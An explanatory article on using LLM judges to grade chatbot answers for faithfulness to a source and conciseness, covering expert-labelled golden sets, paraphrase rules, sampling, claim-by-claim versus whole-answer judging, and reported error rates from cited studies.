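# LLM judges of faithfulness and conciseness: calibration against expert labels and the rejection of accurate paraphrases

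## What judges of faithfulness and conciseness do

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text from another model. An organisation that runs a customer-service bot, or a system that answers staff questions from internal documents, soon has more answers than its people can read, so it writes grading instructions for a second model and has that model grade each answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this the dominant way of evaluating language models. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that some companies use judges alongside human reviewers and others use judges instead of them.

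Organisations often want answers graded for faithfulness and conciseness. An answer is faithful if it keeps to a given source, such as a policy document or the passages a search system has retrieved, and concise if it does so without needless words.

### What goes in and what comes out

A judge of faithfulness receives the question, the source, the answer and a rubric, which gives written criteria and examples for deciding. It returns a verdict (pass or fail, or a number) and usually a short reason. It cannot judge faithfulness without the source. Raja (2026), in *LLM Evaluation*, imagines a support bot that offers 60 days for a return when the policy allows 30. The reply reads well, and a judge that receives only the answer cannot check the deadline.

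OpenAI's *Custom LLM as a Judge to Detect Hallucinations with Braintrust* (2024) prints a complete judge prompt. It contains a question, an expert's answer and the submitted answer, with an instruction to ignore differences of style, grammar and punctuation. The model must set out its reasoning and then pick one of five options:

- the submission holds part of what the expert's answer holds;
- it holds everything in the expert's answer and more;
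- it holds the same details;
- it disagrees with the expert's answer;
- it differs in ways that do not affect the facts.

A few lines of code convert the letter the judge chooses into a score. This judge compares an answer with an expert's answer, not with a source document. Under OpenAI's scoring, a submission that adds detail to the expert's answer gets zero, even if the detail appears in the document both answers are based on. A faithfulness judge that had the document should accept the detail.

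Judges of conciseness sometimes receive little context. A prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) asks for a score from 0 to 5 and supplies only the response, without the question that prompted it. A judge can detect repetition from the response alone, but it cannot tell whether the reader had asked for a particular detail.

### Three answers to one question

In an invented example, a public office has this text on its website: "You must report a change of address within 28 days. Late reports may lead to a penalty of up to £50." A user asks the office's chatbot how long she has to report her new address and what happens if she is late. Here are three possible answers.

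| | Answer | Faithful? | Concise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | You have four weeks to tell us you have moved; if you are late you could be fined as much as £50. | Yes | Yes |
| B | You must report a change of address within 28 days. Late reports will lead to a penalty of £50. | No | Yes |
| C | Thank you for your question about reporting a change of address. You must report a change of address within 28 days, which means that you have a period of 28 days in which to report it. If your report is late, in other words if you do not report the change within the 28 days, this may lead to a penalty, and that penalty may be up to £50. | Yes | No |

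Answer A is an accurate paraphrase. Almost every word differs from the source, but four weeks are 28 days, "could" preserves the uncertainty of "may", and "as much as" preserves the maximum. Answer B is close to a copy, but it is wrong because it presents a possible penalty as certain and a maximum as a fixed amount. Answer C is correct throughout but uses more than three times as many words as A.

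An answer is faithful if every factual statement in it appears in or follows from the source, even if the source is wrong. Suppose the office raised the maximum penalty to £80 last week and forgot to update its website. A judge of faithfulness should still pass Answer A, which is now false, and fail an answer that gives the new figure, which is true but not supported by the source. Arize, a company that sells evaluation software, warns in its documentation that its faithfulness evaluator is not meant for checking general world knowledge. Anyone who needs true answers therefore has to keep the source correct or run a separate check.

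Much of this vocabulary comes from research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had trained annotators mark every stretch of a summary that the original BBC article did not support, which they called a hallucination. They explicitly excluded paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article. A hallucination could still be true. For example, one model's summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not mention the year. Even the journalists' own one-sentence summaries contained hallucinations 77% of the time, mostly because the writers had added background that they knew. By contrast, over 90% of the hallucinations from the best model in the study were false, so unfaithfulness was a good sign of falsehood in those systems.

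*ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) describes conciseness as giving "the shortest answer that still covers the necessary content", so an answer can be too short to be concise. The reply "28 days" is faithful and far shorter than A, but it is not concise because the user also asked what happens if she is late. What counts as necessary depends on the setting. If she had asked only about the deadline, the sentence on the penalty would be superfluous, unless the office had a duty to mention it. *ConCISE* makes the same point about regulatory disclosures in finance, which can look redundant but have to stay.

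An answer can pass on one of these qualities and fail on another, so it makes sense to grade them separately. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 answer pairs for testing judges, as covering refusal, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness as separate dimensions. With a single mark for "quality", B and C would get similar middling scores, and the office couldn't tell which of them could mislead somebody.

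### From counting shared words to LLM judges

Automatic grading of text is older than LLM judges, but the early tools would have scored the unfaithful answer in the example, B, well above the faithful one, A. The standard tool from the 2000s onwards was ROUGE, a family of scores that count how many words, or runs of words, a text shares with a reference text written by a person. If the office's two sentences are the reference, answer A shares only the words "you", "to", "late" and "£50" with it, and no pair of neighbouring words. Of the 19 words in answer B, all but "will" occur in the reference, as do 15 of its 18 neighbouring pairs. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, explains that such scores go wrong because they ignore synonyms and weigh connecting words as heavily as the few words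 that carry the meaning.

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' labels on summaries of 500 articles, using a rank correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was between 0.16 and 0.20 for ROUGE, which they used to measure overlap with the journalist's summary rather than with the article. It was 0.43 for an entailment classifier, a smaller language model that learns from labelled sentence pairs to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

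That was better but still not good, and it did not hold everywhere. *FEQA* (2020) reported no significant correlation between its entailment score and human labels in most cases. FactCC, an early classifier of the same type, labelled each sentence as entailed or not entailed. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) objects that two categories leave no room for cases between a mild paraphrase and an outright invention. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) compared a range of summarisation models and found that those which copied more of the article tended to get higher faithfulness scores, so the score could not show whether a model had understood the article or merely copied sentences from it. This was an early sign of the paraphrase errors that LLM judges still make.

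General-purpose language models took over the work from about 2023. OpenAI's guide supports their use with an example in which the answer is "You can return items within 30 days" and the reference is "You can return items within 30 days of purchase". A measure that counts differing characters marks the answer as incorrect, whereas a language model can assess whether the missing words matter. The software company Vectara had used a purpose-built detection model since 2023 to rank models by how often they hallucinate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes its successor, an LLM judge that works from a pool of hallucinations that people had annotated. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching relevant passages and having a model answer from them.) Malin and colleagues conclude that an LLM evaluator commonly tracks human judgement better than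 any other measure. They also note studies in which it tracked human judgement poorly, and they still treat human evaluation as the gold standard.

### False flags and misses

A judge that passes or fails answers can make two kinds of error. A false flag is a faithful answer marked unfaithful, and a miss is an unfaithful answer marked faithful. Research papers mostly use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but which error each term refers to depends on whether the paper treats a good answer or a detected fault as the positive case, so it helps to check before comparing figures.

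Misses and false flags harm different people. A miss first harms whoever relies on the answer, and then the organisation. In Raja's returns example, the result is an unplanned refund or a customer who feels misled. The user who reads answer B may pay £50 without asking whether the office had any discretion. A false flag mainly affects the team that runs the system, whose staff spend time re-reading good answers or hold back a release that was fine. It can also affect readers. If developers adjust the chatbot until its answers pass, and the judge tends to reject rewording, the chatbot will probably end up repeating the regulations word for word.

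Some judges are too strict and others too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a judge's verdicts on correctness, not faithfulness, with those of human raters. The two agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge was strict. It rejected 15% of the answers that the humans accepted (10.8% of all answers) and accepted about 3% of those that they rejected (0.9% of all answers). Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer.

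AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, found the reverse. It had 14 models check pieces of feedback, some valid and some invalid or hallucinated. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time and caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model of 2025, caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback.

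A single agreement figure can hide this difference. If nine in ten answers are good, a judge that accepts 96% of good answers and rejects 25% of bad ones will agree with the human labels about 89% of the time. That is roughly the same agreement rate as the strict legal judge's, but this judge accepts 75% of the bad answers.

### Why a judge needs checking first

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that an answer's score depends on which model judges it. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge. On 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, a very small model picked the better answer 46% of the time, and the next size up in the same family did so 62% of the time. No judge came first on all four of their datasets. If a team changes its judge and its chatbot's score rises, the rise alone is therefore not evidence that the chatbot improved.

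A judge's score depends not only on the model but also on the prompt, the settings that control randomness in the output, and the parser, which is the code that reads the verdict from the reply. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the code counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for the first answer and kept no record of how often this happened. AICET found that roughly 9.7% of its judges' outputs were malformed or missing, so such failures are not rare. An organisation therefore has to validate the whole configuration, and validate it again if any part changes.

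Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) show in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that judges can depart from their own rubrics, and argue that rankings based on such verdicts may look certain but still be largely noise. According to Google guidance reported by Lagonsin, a judge may also score the same text differently on a second run and may favour longer answers, which would be a problem when judging answer C for conciseness.

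Judges can still be useful, but their scores should not decide a release, or a choice between two chatbots, until someone has compared their verdicts with those of subject experts. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that the usual way of making this comparison, counting exact matches, overstates how well a judge tells good answers from bad because it ignores agreement by chance. Google recommends statistics that correct for chance. These require a golden set, a collection of answers that experts have already labelled, and the labels must be good enough to serve as the standard.

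## Getting experts to label a golden set

To make a golden set, an organisation chooses its experts, writes labelling rules and draws a sample of answers. At least two experts label each answer independently, someone settles their disagreements, and the organisation splits the labelled answers into one set for tuning the judge and another for testing it. The organisation then counts any disagreement with these labels as the judge's error, even when the judge correctly flags an invented detail that the experts overlooked.

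### Choosing the experts

Labellers need to know the field well enough to tell what follows from the source. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had 11 graduate students and engineers, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, label 750 summaries of short passages written by ten language models. In a trial run, the labellers struggled with passages about European sports because they did not know the terms, and the team removed the troublesome samples. A public office cannot remove the difficult parts of its own regulations, so it needs labellers who work with those regulations.

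However, an expert who knows the regulations well may fill a gap from memory and pass a statement that is true but not in the source. The guidelines for *VetScore* (2026), which checks veterinary answers against the passages they cite, therefore told labellers to decide only whether the excerpts supported a claim, even if they suspected the source was wrong.

Forum AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, has one group write its labelling standards and another apply them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company interviews senior practitioners about actual AI answers and asks what led them to each judgement. A small internal group turns the interviews into written standards, each with a rating and a space for the labeller's reasons. A second pool of experts, most of whom had no part in writing the standards, then labels the answers.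 If these experts agree with each other, the standards are probably clear. The authors work for Forum AI and argue for independent expert evaluation, which is the company's business, so their claims about how well the procedure works need more caution than their description of it.

### Deciding what a label means

The labeling rules should first state whether experts are judging faithfulness to the source or truth. The choice matters most when a correct answer adds a detail that isn't in the source.

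Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, labelled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for correctness and then ran seven LLM judges on them. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with the human labels rose when a correctness prompt replaced a faithfulness prompt. Much of the judges' apparent error came from asking them a different question from the one the humans had answered.

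Adding categories beyond pass and fail tends to lower agreement between annotators. Bao and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level) of 0.749 for clearly faithful and clearly unfaithful summaries, but 0.582 once they added a class for doubtful cases. A pass/fail verdict also matches the office's decision about whether an answer may go out. Finer distinctions, such as "lost hedge" or "true but not in the source", are still useful as tags beside the verdict. For conciseness, experts can give a separate pass or fail and mark unnecessary words.

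Rating an answer only as a whole can hide errors in its individual claims. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people rate chatbot replies to medical questions, first as a whole and then section by section. Among short replies in which every section turned out to contain an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

Experts also agree somewhat more on single claims than on full sentences. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) asked 25 clinicians to check 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients against the patients' records. For text written by a language model, the clinicians agreed on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. For text written by doctors, they agreed on 73.3% and 66.6%. But the same text yielded about 2.2 times as many claims as sentences, and splitting sometimes produced nonsense. For example, one sentence listed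 several tests and findings, and the model extracted from it the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes.

A workable compromise is to label each claim and fail the answer if any claim fails. Answer B in the running example makes three claims: the deadline is 28 days, a late report will bring a penalty, and the penalty is £50. The first passes and the other two fail, so the answer fails, and the office can see which claims caused the failure.

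### Settling paraphrase in advance

Published rules differ on how far an answer may depart from the wording of its source. The fact-checking prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) accepts paraphrases, reasonable summaries and inferences that combine several statements. *VetScore* accepts whatever a labeller can reasonably infer. *MedCite* (2025), which concerns citations in medical answers, is stricter and requires the source to support all key terms and concepts explicitly. A labeller who read that literally might reject answer A because the source never mentions "weeks" or a "fine". If two experts hold these different views and have no written rule, a paraphrase's label will depend on which of them reads it.

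The office could settle the usual cases as follows. Its source is again: "You must report a change of address within 28 days. Late reports may lead to a penalty of up to £50."

| Case | Rule | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | The quantities must be equal | "four weeks" | "a month", which may be 31 days |
| Rounding | Allowed if the answer signals it and no reader would act differently | Nothing here, as both figures are limits | "about 30 days" |
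| Synonyms | The words must mean the same to the intended reader | "tell us you have moved" | "you may be prosecuted" |
| Ordinary inference | The source must leave no other conclusion open | "A report on day 40 is late" | "The later you report, the more you pay" |
| Hedges and limits | The answer must keep them | "could be fined as much as £50" | "will lead to a penalty of £50" |
| Added common knowledge | Explaining a word is allowed; adding a fact is not | "a penalty, meaning money you have to pay" | "Until you tell us, letters may go to your old home" |

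Answers A and C pass under these rules and B fails. Even A needs an expert's decision, because it uses "fined" where the source has "penalty". In some areas of law, a court imposes fines and an office imposes penalties. If the difference matters to the office's readers, the rule on synonyms should include it before labelling starts.

Common knowledge is the hardest case. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news report that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, which a summary rendered as winning the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call this a paraphrase, but other readers could not infer it from the report. The researchers treat knowledge of the world, unlike knowledge of language, as external to the source. When a sentence does not follow from the document alone but outside knowledge supports it,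 their labellers give it a separate label and must link to a reliable web page that supports it. About 9% of the 2,044 sentences in their set fell into this class, so a team with no rule for such sentences could end up with many inconsistent labels.

They also have a rule for summaries that drop a hedge. If the document attributes a claim to an unnamed source, they treat the claim as uncertain, and they label a summary that states it as fact unsupported.

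### How grouping the labels changes a judge's score

FaithBench shows how much depends on such rules. Bao and colleagues used four labels:

- *consistent*, for a summary with no hallucination;
- *benign*, for an addition that the passage does not contain but that common sense, reasoning or world knowledge supports, such as "Joe Biden" where the passage has only "President Biden";
- *questionable*, for cases on which people may differ, such as "almost 3 hours" for 2 hours 45 minutes;
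- *unwanted*, for clear hallucinations, such as "The Earth was flat" where the passage reads "The Earth was believed flat".

To test automatic detectors, FaithBench gave each summary the worst label that any labeller had given any part of it, then counted consistent and benign summaries as faithful and the rest as hallucinated. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which shares several authors with FaithBench, instead used the most severe label that a majority had given and excluded the 151 of 750 summaries labelled benign or questionable. Accepting "almost 3 hours" is therefore a miss under the first scheme but not an error under the second. Rejecting "Joe Biden" is a false flag under the first, while the second excludes the case.

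The later paper also prints how often its judge, FaithJudge, passed summaries with each majority label. Regrouping those counts gives three sets of error rates for the same verdicts:

| Grouping | False-flag rate | Share of unfaithful summaries missed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and benign are faithful; questionable and unwanted are unfaithful | 21% | 22% |
| Consistent is faithful, unwanted is unfaithful, and the rest are left out | 13% | 19% |
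| Only consistent is faithful | 13% | 28% |

The second grouping makes the judge look best because it removes the difficult cases. It is reasonable for comparing judges on clear errors, but an office whose chatbot rounds figures and adds background would learn little from it about how the judge treats such answers. The office should keep the detailed tags and report the grouping with every score.

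Intermediate labels can also hide clear mistakes. One FaithBench passage said that five holes-in-one in a day had equalled a record, but a summary attributed the record to one golfer's two holes-in-one. Two of the four labellers called this questionable and one called it benign. Ding and colleagues, who relabelled the material, classed it as fabricated.

### Drawing the sample

A random sample of real answers shows how often the chatbot is unfaithful and how often the judge errs. But if the chatbot is good, the sample will contain few unfaithful answers, and the estimate of how many the judge misses will be imprecise. In the medical data of Cecil and Freedman, the first labellers unanimously found an error in only six sections. An LLM judge caught five of them, or 83%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 43% to 100%. If a judge catches 80% of 50 unfaithful answers, the margin of error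 is about 11 percentage points either way. With 100 answers it is about 8, so 100 unfaithful answers is a reasonable minimum for the test part.

Finding 100 unfaithful answers by labelling a random sample takes a lot of expert time. According to *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts each needed 20 hours to label 100 machine-written patient summaries. If 5% of an organisation's answers are unfaithful, it would have to label about 2,000 to find 100. At 12 minutes per answer, the same rate as in the paper, each expert would need 400 hours.

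Most teams include more suspected errors than a random sample would contain. Bao and colleagues chose passages with summaries on which existing detectors disagreed, and Goldfarb and colleagues oversampled rare categories. Such sets are good for finding failures but don't show how common those failures are. Bao and colleagues warn that their results hold only for difficult samples.

An organisation can correct for enrichment if it records how it selected each answer. Suppose the office has 5,000 answers, of which an existing judge has flagged 500 as unfaithful and passed 4,500. Experts label 150 from each pile and find 60 unfaithful answers among the flagged ones and 3 among the passed ones. In the labelled sample, 21% of answers are unfaithful and the judge has missed 3 of 63, or 5%. Scaling these results up to the full piles gives about 200 unfaithful answers among the flagged and 90 among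 the passed. The true rate of unfaithful answers is therefore nearer 6%, and the judge misses about 31% of them. The 31% estimate depends on only three labelled answers, so the office should label more of the passed pile before relying on it.

The office should also include plenty of faithful answers that paraphrase the source, as answer A does. If nearly all the faithful answers copy the source, the office cannot use the set to test whether the judge rejects accurate paraphrases.

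### Labelling and settling disagreements

Each expert should work alone at first and record a verdict, the supporting or conflicting words in the source, and a short reason. On the form in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), labellers pick up to three source sentences as evidence. The form also has separate boxes to use if the source is unusable or the labeller cannot tell, so labellers don't have to record a guess as a verdict.

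Disagreement at this stage is normal. In FaithBench, agreement in the first, independent round was sometimes no better than chance. It rose considerably after the labellers discussed their differences, although the organisers encouraged them to keep their original labels if they were confident. The final agreement figure partly measures the effect of the discussion, so a team should keep the first-round labels as well.

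Experts tend to disagree most about the unfaithful items. In the study by Chung and colleagues, agreement fell to between 31% and 34% on statements that at least one of the three clinicians had marked as not supported. Selecting statements this way automatically lowers the figure, but the result still means that experts disagreed about many of the "unfaithful" labels. The team used the majority vote of the three clinicians. Two more physicians labelled the 478 statements that the vote did not settle, and if those two disagreed, they discussed the case with a third physician.

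Forum AI has a senior expert decide individual disputes. When experts keep disagreeing about the same standard, the company revises its wording or its rating scale. It refers disagreements it considers reasonable to a larger group, which decides by majority vote if it cannot agree. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a single final label hides ambiguity that may matter. A simple remedy is to mark such items as contested and report the judge's score with and without them.

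Clearer label definitions do not always make experts agree. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), medical experts checked claims from Reddit posts against research abstracts, and their agreement stayed low even after the researchers clarified the definitions. For the next round, the researchers removed claims that randomised trials could not settle, gave the experts the key elements of each claim and improved the search for evidence. If the office's experts cannot agree on an answer, the regulation may be ambiguous, or the search system may have retrieved the wrong passage.

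### Errors that the experts miss

Two experts can also agree on a wrong label. Cecil and Freedman tested this with chatbot replies about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers labelled the replies first. Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors and sent 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed among the labellers or between a labeller and GPT-5, to general practitioners and professional fact-checkers. An individual first-pass labeller had found only about 20% of the errors marked in the resulting labels. The medical professionals found fewer than the students and AI researchers, perhaps because they, unlike the other two groups, were not told to consult a source.

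The new labels made the judge look far more accurate. On sections where the first labellers had all agreed, only 2% of GPT-5's flags matched an error they had marked. After adjudication, 90% of its flags were correct. If a judge seems to raise many false flags, experts should therefore re-examine a sample of them before anyone changes the judge.

The 20% figure does not carry over directly to faithfulness, because these labellers were judging medical accuracy, mostly without a given source. The adjudicators also sometimes counted faulty citations and missing information, which the original instructions had left out. Having the source should make the task easier, but experts can still disagree. The two experts who labelled the patient summaries had the source, and on average they agreed on only 0.67 of the 1.14 hallucinations marked per summary.

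A second pass with a language model is a cheap way to find candidate errors. Ding and colleagues ran five models over their labels and reviewed every item on which any model disagreed. One risk is that the golden set will favour the judge under test if that judge also supplies the candidates. When Cecil and Freedman scored fresh runs of GPT-5 and another model, Gemini, whose flags no adjudicator had reviewed, the share of correct flags dropped from 90% to between 81% and 83%. The other risk is that a persuasive but mistaken comment from the model sways the adjudicator. In 8% of cases, the medical experts first saw no error but changed their minds after reading the comments. It is safer to use a different model for the search and to have adjudicators record a verdict before they see its reasons.

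Adjudication does not make the labels certain either. When two medical experts reviewed the same disputed section, they disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time.

### Splitting the set

The last step is to set aside part of the golden set for testing, which nobody consults while tuning the judge's prompt. All answers based on the same source should go in the same part. FaithBench has ten summaries of each passage, and if some were used for tuning and others for testing, the judge could do well because its prompt already covered the errors that passage tends to cause. FaithJudge deliberately shows the judge the other nine summaries and their labels when it grades each one. Its scores therefore apply to passages that people have already annotated, and an office whose sources change every month should expect the judge to do worse.

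The tuning and test parts both need unfaithful answers and accurate paraphrases, and experts should label both parts under the same final rules. Goldfarb and colleagues fix their standards before they tune a judge, so that nobody can improve its score by redefining the labels. They also measure agreement between experts separately on each part. When two experts who had not helped write the standards classified the types of source that AI answers cited, their agreement (alpha) was 0.82 on the tuning part and 0.83 on the test part. For a rarer category, state-controlled outlets, alpha fell from 0.93 on the tuning part to 0.69 on the test part, just above the company's minimum of 0.67.

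These results concern the quality of news sources, and the company has not yet reported results for factual accuracy. The paper also concludes that prompt engineering cannot replace expert guidance, based on a comparison with two AI agents that wrote their own grading rules without seeing any expert labels and had one round of revision. The comparison supports giving a judge the experts' standards, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit an organisation could get from a good prompt and a small golden set.

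## Building a judge of faithfulness

A judge can label an answer claim by claim, as experts can, to identify which statement made the answer fail. It can also give a single verdict on the whole answer, which is simpler and often cheaper.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The claim-by-claim method has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that a reader could check one at a time.
2. For each claim, find the passages in the source that bear on it.
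3. Decide whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does not settle it ("not found").
4. Combine the claim verdicts into a score or a verdict for the answer.

Suppose the public office's chatbot gives a new answer, D: "You must tell us when you move, and you have four weeks to do it. If you are late, you may have to pay a penalty of up to £50. You can report the move online." The source is the same two sentences as before, and the table quotes the part relevant to each claim.

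| Claim in answer D | Passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. You must report a change of address | "You must report a change of address" | Supported |
| 2. You have four weeks to report it | "within 28 days" | Supported |
| 3. A late report may lead to a penalty | "Late reports may lead to a penalty" | Supported |
| 4. The penalty is at most £50 | "up to £50" | Supported |
| 5. You can report the move online | None | Not found |

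Claim 5 fails even if the office has an online form, because the source doesn't mention one. If the answer had given 30 days, the source would contradict claim 2. Both verdicts count against the answer, but they suggest different repairs. A contradicted claim usually means the chatbot misread the source, while "not found" may mean the search system didn't fetch the right page.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a full system of this kind. The model that splits the answer into claims is given only the answer, so the source can't affect how it words them. Answer B, for example, changed "may lead to a penalty" to "will lead to a penalty". A splitter that also had the source might write the claim with "may", and the check would then miss the error. The splitter also has to keep negations, quantities, times and words such as "may" and "must".

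### Two ways to score the claims

The usual score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Answer D scores 4/5, or 80%. Under the stricter rule suggested above for the experts' labels, claim 5 alone makes D fail. Yu and colleagues use the strict rule, as does *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a version with three outcomes. A text is contradicted if any claim is contradicted, unsettled if no claim is contradicted but at least one is unsettled, and supported otherwise.

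The two scores can differ widely for the same system. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, applied both to eight systems that answer legal questions. On 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a system using GPT-5 had the lowest rate of bad claims, an average of 1.5% of the claims in each answer. But its answers made nearly 18 claims each, and 30 of the answers (20.1%) contained at least one bad claim, half of them exactly one. A system using the older model Mixtral had about three times the rate of bad claims, 4.7%, but made only six claims per answer, and a similar share of its answers (21.5%) contained at least one bad claim. The paper's separate rates for contradicted claims are less usable, because several exceed the overall rates that should include them.

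The strict rule fits the office's decision better, because one invented deadline can mislead a reader even if every other statement is correct. Long answers are more likely to fail it because they contain more claims, so the office should report the average number of claims beside the failure rate. The ratio still helps distinguish an answer with one error from one that is mostly invented.

### Judging the whole answer at once

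A whole-answer judge receives the same material and returns one verdict. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the judge an article, a question and an answer, and has it decide whether the article supports every part of the answer. The prompt allows direct inferences and remarks that make no specific factual claim, such as an offer of further help. The judge reasons first and then picks one of two labels.

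A judge that scores a whole answer at once may pass an unfaithful statement because the rest of the answer is well supported. *CREDENCE* describes how strong evidence for two of three assertions can outweigh a contradiction of the third. But a whole-answer judge sees every statement in context and cannot make errors in splitting the answer into claims.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compared the two approaches on four sets of human-labelled summaries, using three published prompts. One prompt, from the evaluation toolkit RAGAS, checks a list of claims that a separate model had extracted. The other two, from the FACTS Grounding benchmark and a 2023 paper by Luo and colleagues, judge the whole summary. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries passed and the share of unfaithful ones caught, so guessing would score 50%.

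| Model | Claim by claim (RAGAS) | Whole summary (FACTS Grounding) | Whole summary (Luo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72B | 70.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 65.4% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |

The strongest models did better judging whole summaries, while the small Llama model did much better judging one claim at a time. But the prompt changed along with the method, and in the Qwen-2.5 72B row, changing the prompt alone moved the result by eight points. The paper also tested seven small purpose-built detectors, which don't need a prompt. Four did better judging one claim at a time and three did better judging whole summaries. All these models have since been superseded, so the table is a poor guide to which method would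 work better with a current model.

A newer comparison, *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), holds more constant. Each model received the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions under two prompts, and did everything in one reply. With one prompt, the judge split the answer into claims; with the other, it applied a rubric to the answer as a whole. On 400 answers, half of them common misconceptions that contradicted the reference, splitting was right 96% to 98% of the time and the rubric 93% to 97%. Splitting was more accurate for all four models, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Splitting did worse on two other datasets, where the label also depended on whether the answer was complete. These results provide little evidence about paraphrase, because every fully supported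 answer in the main test was an exact copy of the reference.

Yu and colleagues report a larger gain from splitting, though for their own system. On 408 answers, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.776, against 0.424 for the best alternative they tried. They removed parts of the system in turn and found that most of the improvement came from checking claims against short stretches of the source. The system still missed 28% of the unfaithful answers, and about 15% of the answers it flagged were faithful. By contrast, *MiniCheck* (2024) had found that splitting sentences further made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and multiplied the cost by two to four.

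Neither method is reliably more accurate, so a team should run both on its own golden set. If they are about equally accurate, the claim-by-claim judge is better for anyone who has to act on the verdicts, because its output shows which statement failed.

### How splitting goes wrong

Splitting can remove context that a claim needs. In answer D, the sentence about lateness could become the claim "You may have to pay a penalty." This claim omits "if you are late", so a judge could reasonably find that the source does not support it and wrongly flag the sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the pieces only to find relevant passages, then scores those passages against the full original claim.

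The opposite fault is to treat two claims as one. "Late reports will lead to a penalty of up to £50" gives the correct maximum but is wrong to say "will". A judge that finds a matching amount in the source may mark the whole sentence as faithful.

Double counting distorts the ratio. If answer D went on to say "That is 28 days", and the splitter listed this as a sixth claim, the score would rise from 80% to 83% even though the sentence adds no new information. If the splitter instead merged claims 1 and 2, and claims 3 and 4, the score would fall to 67%. The strict rule fails the answer in all three cases, which is another reason to prefer it. Two chatbots' ratios are comparable only if the same splitter, with the same instructions, produced the claims.

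A claim that the splitter leaves out never gets checked. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) tested models on explaining decisions in Formula 1 races from timing data. The scoring program covered only certain kinds of claim, such as the lap of a pit stop. One model named a driver, Verstappen, who was not in the data it received, and credited a manoeuvre with swinging the title fight. It got a perfect score because the program covered neither kind of claim.

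*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports how common such faults are. Two of its authors checked by hand 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. One claim misstated the text, 13 did not make sense alone and 3 were missing. The error rate per claim was low, but each text had about 27 claims, so there was more than one fault per text on average. Under the strict rule, a single garbled claim can make a good answer fail.

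A team can check for these faults before running the judge. *DecMetrics* (2025) recombines the extracted claims and uses a language model to test whether they cover the original statement. Reading 20 or 30 answers alongside their extracted claims would also show most of the recurring faults.

Splitting a claim cleanly can still make the judge less accurate if the later steps are weak. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) argues that splitting helps only if the judge gets the right evidence for each piece and labels each piece reliably. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking claims about numbers into yes/no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the main point.

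### What a quoted passage guarantees

Many prompts require the judge to quote the source passage on which it bases each verdict. A few lines of code can then check that the quotation occurs in the source, which rules out invented evidence. A human reviewer can also check a verdict in seconds, without searching the whole document.

But a genuine quotation may not support the claim. The judge could quote "up to £50" as support for the claim that the penalty is £50, and the code would not detect the error.

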